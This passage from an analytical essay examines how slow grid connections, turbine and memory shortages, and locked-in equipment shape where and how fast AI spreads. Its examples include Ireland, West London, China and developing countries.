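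How much time this saves depends on what else the project is waiting for. The site described earlier needed a one-year connection study, a transformer that took two and a half years to arrive, and six months of installation and testing. If these steps happened one after another, cutting the study to a month with AI would reduce the total from four years to just over three. But a developer who had ordered the transformer on the first day would save nothing, because it would still take two and a half years to arrive.

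A building project, like a firm, gains only a limited amount if AI does only its paperwork. To make a project ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up steps that take up at least 90% of its time, so better studies and designs alone would probably not refute premise 4.

Faster studies could save more time by shortening queues. Suppose a grid operator's engineers finish 100 studies a year, receive 100 new applications a year and have 300 waiting. A new applicant waits three years. If AI let the engineers finish 200 a year, they would clear the backlog in three years, and after that applicants would hardly wait. American power plant projects seem to spend more time waiting for engineers or decisions than being studied, so shortening queues may save a lot of time.

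AI could also make applications cheaper to prepare. If developers responded by submitting twice as many speculative projects, the engineers would still have as large a backlog. Larger deposits could discourage speculative applications, as could the stricter readiness tests that American regulators have already introduced.

AI could speed up work on building sites by directing human crews, even before robots can help. If this made crews 50% more productive, two years of work would take 16 months, provided materials arrived on time. Some projects, such as xAI's first data centre in Memphis, already go much faster than average without AI direction. AI could help more builders match the best ones, but they couldn't all get priority for the same turbines.

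AI may even lengthen waits before it shortens them. Binder expects the arrival of AGI to set off a rush for machinery and construction workers, pushing up the prices of physical goods and drawing more people into factories. Until robots can do more of the work, every investment in future capacity will compete with other projects for some of the same equipment and workers.

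## How infrastructure steers where AI spreads first

Waits for power and equipment vary by place and by buyer, so slow infrastructure can affect where AI spreads and who gets it first, as well as how fast it spreads.

### Data centres go where power comes soonest

A developer choosing between two sites usually cares more about the date of the grid connection than about the price of electricity. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that starting a year late costs a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its life. To start a year sooner, the developer should be willing to pay at least twice the usual American price for power.

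European developers also seem to give more weight to the wait for a grid connection than to electricity costs. TechRadar's *European data center builders could be waiting six years to get connected* describes a survey by AVK in which 49% of respondents considered the wait when choosing a site and only 22% considered electricity costs. AVK put the average wait for a European site of more than 100 MW at 6.1 years, though it supplies power equipment and so has a commercial interest in drawing attention to such waits.

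Long waits for grid connections are already moving data centre construction away from Europe's established markets. Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin had only 37% of the capacity that opened in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *63% of Europe's new data centre capacity is now going somewhere* (2026). A connection in the most congested of these markets can take ten years or more, but waits are much shorter in Spain, Portugal, Italy, Belgium and the Nordic countries. One quarter is weak evidence, because only about 700 MW opened and a single large site could change the shares. But the think tank Ember also expects a shift and says half of Europe's capacity could be outside the five markets by 2035, according to Reuters' *Poor grid planning could shift Europe's data centre geography, report says* (2025).

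Developers who move elsewhere can soon create a new queue for grid connections there. Denmark's grid operator paused new connections in 2026 after applications reached 60 GW, more than eight times the country's peak demand. In Alberta, Canada, developers requested 16 GW for data centres, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily capped new connections at 1.2 GW.

The IEA found that about 65% of the data centre capacity under construction worldwide is in existing clusters. Of 21 very large AI data centres in the United States, 19 are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. Developers don't always choose the site with the quickest grid connection, because they also need fibre-optic cables, skilled workers and often customers nearby.

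### Why China's power has not been enough

China adds power plants much faster than the United States. According to The Star's *The AI boom needs electricity, but Western grids are strained* (2026), China added about 445 GW of capacity in the first eleven months of 2025, while American officials expected the United States to add 64 GW in the whole year. Much of the Chinese capacity was wind and solar, which produce less electricity per gigawatt than a gas or nuclear plant that runs all day, but the gap is still very large.

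An analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) claims that China has kept its generating capacity 80 to 100% above peak demand, compared with about 15% for American grids. The Chinese figure probably overstates the spare power if it counts solar farms at full capacity, since they produce nothing on a winter evening.

Most AI computing power has gone to the United States, though China should be well ahead if electricity alone decided where it goes. American export controls limit China's access to the best chips, and a data centre has little use for spare electricity without them. Because data centres need both, slow grids influence where AI goes mainly among places that can get the chips.

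### Ireland and West London

Ireland attracted data centres early, and they now use more electricity than all its urban households. The national statistics office, the CSO, publishes the figures:

| Year | Data centres' use (GWh) | Share of national electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | 5% |
| 2018 | 2,182 | 8% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 14% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 21% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 23% |

Data centres caused about three-quarters of the growth in Irish electricity use over those ten years. They are concentrated around Dublin. Ember's *Grids for data centres* reports that data centres used almost 80% of the city's electricity in 2023, compared with between 33% and 42% in Amsterdam, London and Frankfurt.

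Ireland largely stopped approving new grid connections for data centres in 2021 and lifted the freeze only in December 2025. Their electricity use nearly doubled in the meantime, presumably because companies that already had agreements kept building and filling their sites. A freeze on new connections can therefore take years to slow the growth in demand.

Ireland's energy regulator, the CRU, now requires each new data centre to provide enough generation or storage to match its maximum demand from the grid. The owner must also cover 80% of the centre's yearly use with new Irish renewable projects, but has six years to get these running. Grid operators must consider whether the grid has spare capacity at the exact location.

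The CRU cites a forecast that data centres will use 31% of Ireland's electricity by 2034. The same forecast put their use in 2025 at 9.4 TWh, well above the 7.7 TWh that the CSO measured, so it may be too high. (The two may also define data centres differently.)

Other electricity users can end up paying for the growth of data centres. A report commissioned by the campaign group Friends of the Earth estimates that data centres add €90 a year to Irish household bills, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres account for almost one quarter of Irish electricity usage* (2026). A study for Virginia's legislature found that data centres there were paying their full share of current costs, but it expected the power plants and lines needed for future growth to add $14 to $37 to a typical household's monthly bill (Marciniak, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical,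 and Social Transformation*, 2026). Where a grid has spare capacity, however, a new customer can share its fixed costs and lower everyone's bills.

From 2022 the grid in the West London boroughs of Ealing, Hillingdon and Hounslow had no capacity left, and some housing developers heard they might wait until 2037 for a connection. Strauss (2024), in *West London electricity capacity constraints and energy planning*, attributes the shortage to an influx of large users such as data centres. Marciniak adds that population growth and electrification also contributed. The grid company allocated capacity on a first-come, first-served basis, so a block of flats had to wait behind any data centre that had applied earlier, regardless of which was more valuable.

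Most of the homes did not have to wait for new lines. According to the Greater London Authority's *West London Electricity Capacity Constraints Update* (2025), officials and the grid company had found power for stalled sites with 11,690 planned homes by February 2025. Some developers accepted a small supply at first and more each year as residents moved in. The grid company also checked how much of their reserved capacity customers were using. Some customers had overestimated their needs or cancelled their projects, which freed enough capacity to make offers to all 34 developers on the authority's list.

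Much of the shortage was therefore due to reservations rather than a lack of electricity. That kind of shortage can be fixed faster, but only once. The grid company also tried to pay local users to cut their demand at busy times, but it missed its targets because too few local batteries and generators could take part. The main upgrade was still due in 2037.

### Where AI runs and where people use it

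A Londoner can use a chatbot that runs in Narvik, Norway, some 2,100 km away. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a signal takes at least 21 milliseconds to get there and back. Hardly anybody would notice that delay in a reply that takes several seconds to write.

Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, rates how easily different kinds of AI work can move. Training is the hardest to move because its chips must constantly exchange data. Inference, the everyday running of a finished model, is easier to move but should stay fairly close to users, and batch work that can wait is the easiest. The rating for training applies to splitting or relocating a job that needs a large cluster. Before building the cluster, a company can choose almost any place with enough power, because users don't care where a model was trained. Being close to users matters for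 live speech or gaming, but much less for an agent that works for an hour.

The location of data centres is a poor guide to where people will use AI software. The IEA notes that 60% of the world's people live in countries that together have only 9% of data-centre capacity, yet most of those with a phone and a connection can already use a chatbot. Location matters more for electricity bills, tax revenue and control over computing and data. A government that worries about losing access to foreign computing, or that requires companies to store its citizens' data domestically, has reason to want data centres even where power is slow to arrive.

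Physical AI, unlike AI software, needs power where people use it. Three charging sites for buses, taxis and private cars were among the projects in West London that needed help to get connected to the grid. A depot for electric driverless taxis would need a similar connection. Data centres built for AI software could therefore delay physical AI in the same area, even if the software's users are mostly abroad.

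### Who gets scarce computing

When there isn't enough computing for everyone, prices and contracts ration it. Suppose a server costs $10 an hour to rent, and a shortage raises the price to $20. A programmer whose agent does $100 worth of work in an hour will keep paying, but someone who uses the hour to make a video worth $12 to them will stop. A question that takes the server one second still costs only about half a cent, so hardly anyone will stop asking short questions. Scarcity therefore cuts uses that need a lot of computing but produce little value, while cheap questions and valuable office work continue.

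The IEA reports that memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. AI is the main cause. High-bandwidth memory takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and a leading AI system is expected to contain more than 1,000 gigabytes of it by 2027. The capacity needed to make that much could instead supply 375 phones with 8 gigabytes each. Buyers of phones and laptops therefore compete with AI companies for memory even if they never rent a server, and so will buyers of robots.

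AI companies appear to be selling more computing to customers who pay more. The IEA says the main model providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times as much revenue, so revenue per user rose by about two-thirds. Some of this increase may come from people using AI more, or from businesses replacing casual users, rather than from higher prices for the same service. AI companies also use a lot of computing for their own research, which leaves less for customers.

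Long contracts protect some buyers from rising prices. AI-focused cloud companies signed up for 420 MW of European data-centre capacity in the second quarter of 2026, nearly five times as much as a year earlier. Amazon has a contract for up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft has one for 835 MW from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to restart in 2027. The restart would add electricity to the grid, while the Susquehanna contract mostly changes who gets power from a plant that was already running.

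Small companies and universities seldom have the money for such commitments. Marciniak points out that a company with its own cloud business can reserve scarce chips and spread the cost over many services. Marciniak also cites a study of 171,394 computer-science papers, which found that large technology firms and elite universities gained ground as deep learning spread, while lower-ranked universities lost ground. The study predates the current shortage, but unequal access to computing appeared to be an important cause even then. Smaller models and models that anyone can download reduce the disadvantage, but someone still has to supply the chips to run them.

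Rationing by price also affects which countries use AI most, even though the services cross borders easily. If an agent needs $5 of computing to save an hour of work, a firm that pays its staff $40 an hour will use it, but a firm in a poorer country that pays $3 will not. This barrier may not last long. If the cost of a task fell tenfold a year, as the energy used per task recently has, saving the same hour would take 50 cents of computing a year later. The firm in the poorer country would then be about a year behind on each task, but it could stay behind as new uses that need more computing appeared.

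### How today's equipment limits later choices

Under Salter's rule, a machine is worth replacing only when the total cost of a new one is less than the cost of running the old one. This leads to lock-in, where old equipment limits later choices.

Climate researchers Steven Davis, Ken Caldeira and Damon Matthews set out a way to measure this in *Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure* (2010). They listed the world's power plants, factories, vehicles and other equipment that burns fossil fuel, estimated how many years each kind had left, and multiplied that by its yearly emissions. The total, called committed emissions, came to about 496 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the following 50 years (range 282 to 701 billion). They calculated that this would warm the world by about 1.3°C compared with pre-industrial times, so most of the danger came from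 equipment nobody had built yet.

Nine years later, much of it existed. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong et al., 2019) put the total at 658 billion tonnes, with another 188 billion from power plants that companies planned to build. Older equipment had fewer years left to run by then, but China and India in particular had built many new power plants. Existing equipment alone would now emit more than the limit for a good chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C.

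Committed emissions are what equipment will emit if its owners run it for the usual number of hours until the usual age. They are not a forecast, because owners sometimes retire equipment sooner, as American utilities did with many coal plants.

The same method works for gas turbines at data centres. A 1 GW site that uses 70% of its capacity on average would use about 6.1 TWh of electricity a year. If all of it came from turbines that are 40% efficient, as the IEA assumes in its cost estimates, the site would emit about 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Over the 32-year service life that BEA gives for turbines, committed emissions would be about 100 million tonnes.

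Many developers say they need on-site turbines only until a grid connection arrives, and will then keep them as backup. If the turbines ran the site for five years and then for only 200 hours a year, they would emit about 18 million tonnes over the same 32 years, a cut of more than 80%. But much of that saving would disappear if the grid then supplied the site with electricity from gas plants.

Temporary on-site power has worked as planned in at least one case. xAI's first Memphis site reduced its use of turbines when it got a 150 MW grid connection.

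But owners could have a financial reason to keep their turbines running. With gas at $4 per million British thermal units, the price in the IEA's American example, fuel for a 40% efficient turbine costs about $34 per megawatt-hour. Large industrial users in the cheapest American states pay about $60 per megawatt-hour for grid electricity. Turbines cost more than grid power when the purchase price and the necessary spare units are included, but once the owner has paid for them, running them could be cheaper than using the grid. The real gap would be smaller, since running turbines constantly adds to maintenance and part of the grid price is a fixed charge that the owner pays either way. Local pollution limits could still force an owner to switch to the grid.

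Turbines are so scarce that an owner who no longer needed them might sell them to another data centre, where they would keep burning gas.

These turbines would add little to the world's committed emissions. Twenty gigawatts of them, about the middle of the IEA's forecast for 2030, would emit about 1.3 billion tonnes over 32 years, assuming the usual reserve units are included. That is 0.2% of Tong and colleagues' total. Even the roughly 100 GW that developers have planned would add only about 1%. The larger effect may be on utilities, which have less reason to build a line to a site that already has its own power.

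The IEA says a data centre's cooling efficiency is largely fixed when it is built. An older site may use 1.6 units of electricity for each unit that reaches the computers, compared with 1.2 at the best new ones, so it needs a third more power for the same work. Old grid connections also affect where new data centres go. The German utility Uniper is investing €5 billion to reuse the sites of old power plants, where the connections already exist. The locations chosen for coal plants fifty years ago may therefore determine where AI runs in the 2030s.

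### Can countries with little infrastructure skip a stage?

Countries with few old machines have little to scrap, so they might be able to go straight to the newest technology. Economists call this leapfrogging, and the usual example is the mobile phone. Sub-Saharan Africa never had more than about two fixed telephone lines per 100 people, but by the early 2020s it had more than 80 mobile subscriptions per 100. Most families' first telephone was a mobile phone, which didn't need a wire to their home.

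Mobile networks could spread without telephone wires because one mast serves thousands of people by radio. Factories abroad made the handsets cheaply in huge numbers, and users could buy them one at a time. Phones also need so little electricity that a family without a grid connection could charge one from a small solar panel or at a shop. A diesel generator could run the mast. Mobile phones replaced the telephone network but not the electricity grid.

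AI software can spread in the same way, as long as somebody else runs the data centre. The economist Michael Spence (2025) argues that open models help countries that lack the computing capacity to build the largest models. But he also lists a reliable electricity supply, computing capacity and mobile internet as requirements for wide use. A country can rent computing from abroad, but it still needs reliable electricity at home for its offices, phone masts and factories.

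Running AI in domestic data centres takes far more power than charging phones. A 100 MW data centre, small by current standards, uses as much electricity in a day as charging 160 million phones. It could generate its own power, as some American sites do, but that takes spare turbines, a steady supply of fuel and a lot of money. The IEA estimates that on-site gas power as reliable as the local grid would cost $190 to $300 per megawatt-hour at European gas prices. A poor country that imports its gas would probably face similar costs. Solar panels and batteries, which come in small units as phones do, may eventually make on-site generation easier, but a data centre that runs all night needs a great many of them.

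Robots seem more promising, because each one needs little power. One that draws 500 watts for 17 hours a day would use 8.5 kilowatt-hours, which four or five solar panels could supply in a sunny country. Low wages are the bigger obstacle. Davidson and Hadshar's $100,000 robot pays for itself in five months at American wages, but would take more than five and a half years if the six labourers it replaces each earned $3,000 a year. A country with no old machines to replace may also have the least reason to buy new ones until they become much cheaper.

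China, probably the most successful latecomer, built power plants and lines on an enormous scale before putting robots in factories with a reliable electricity supply. Spence notes that the country installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and has almost half of all those in use.
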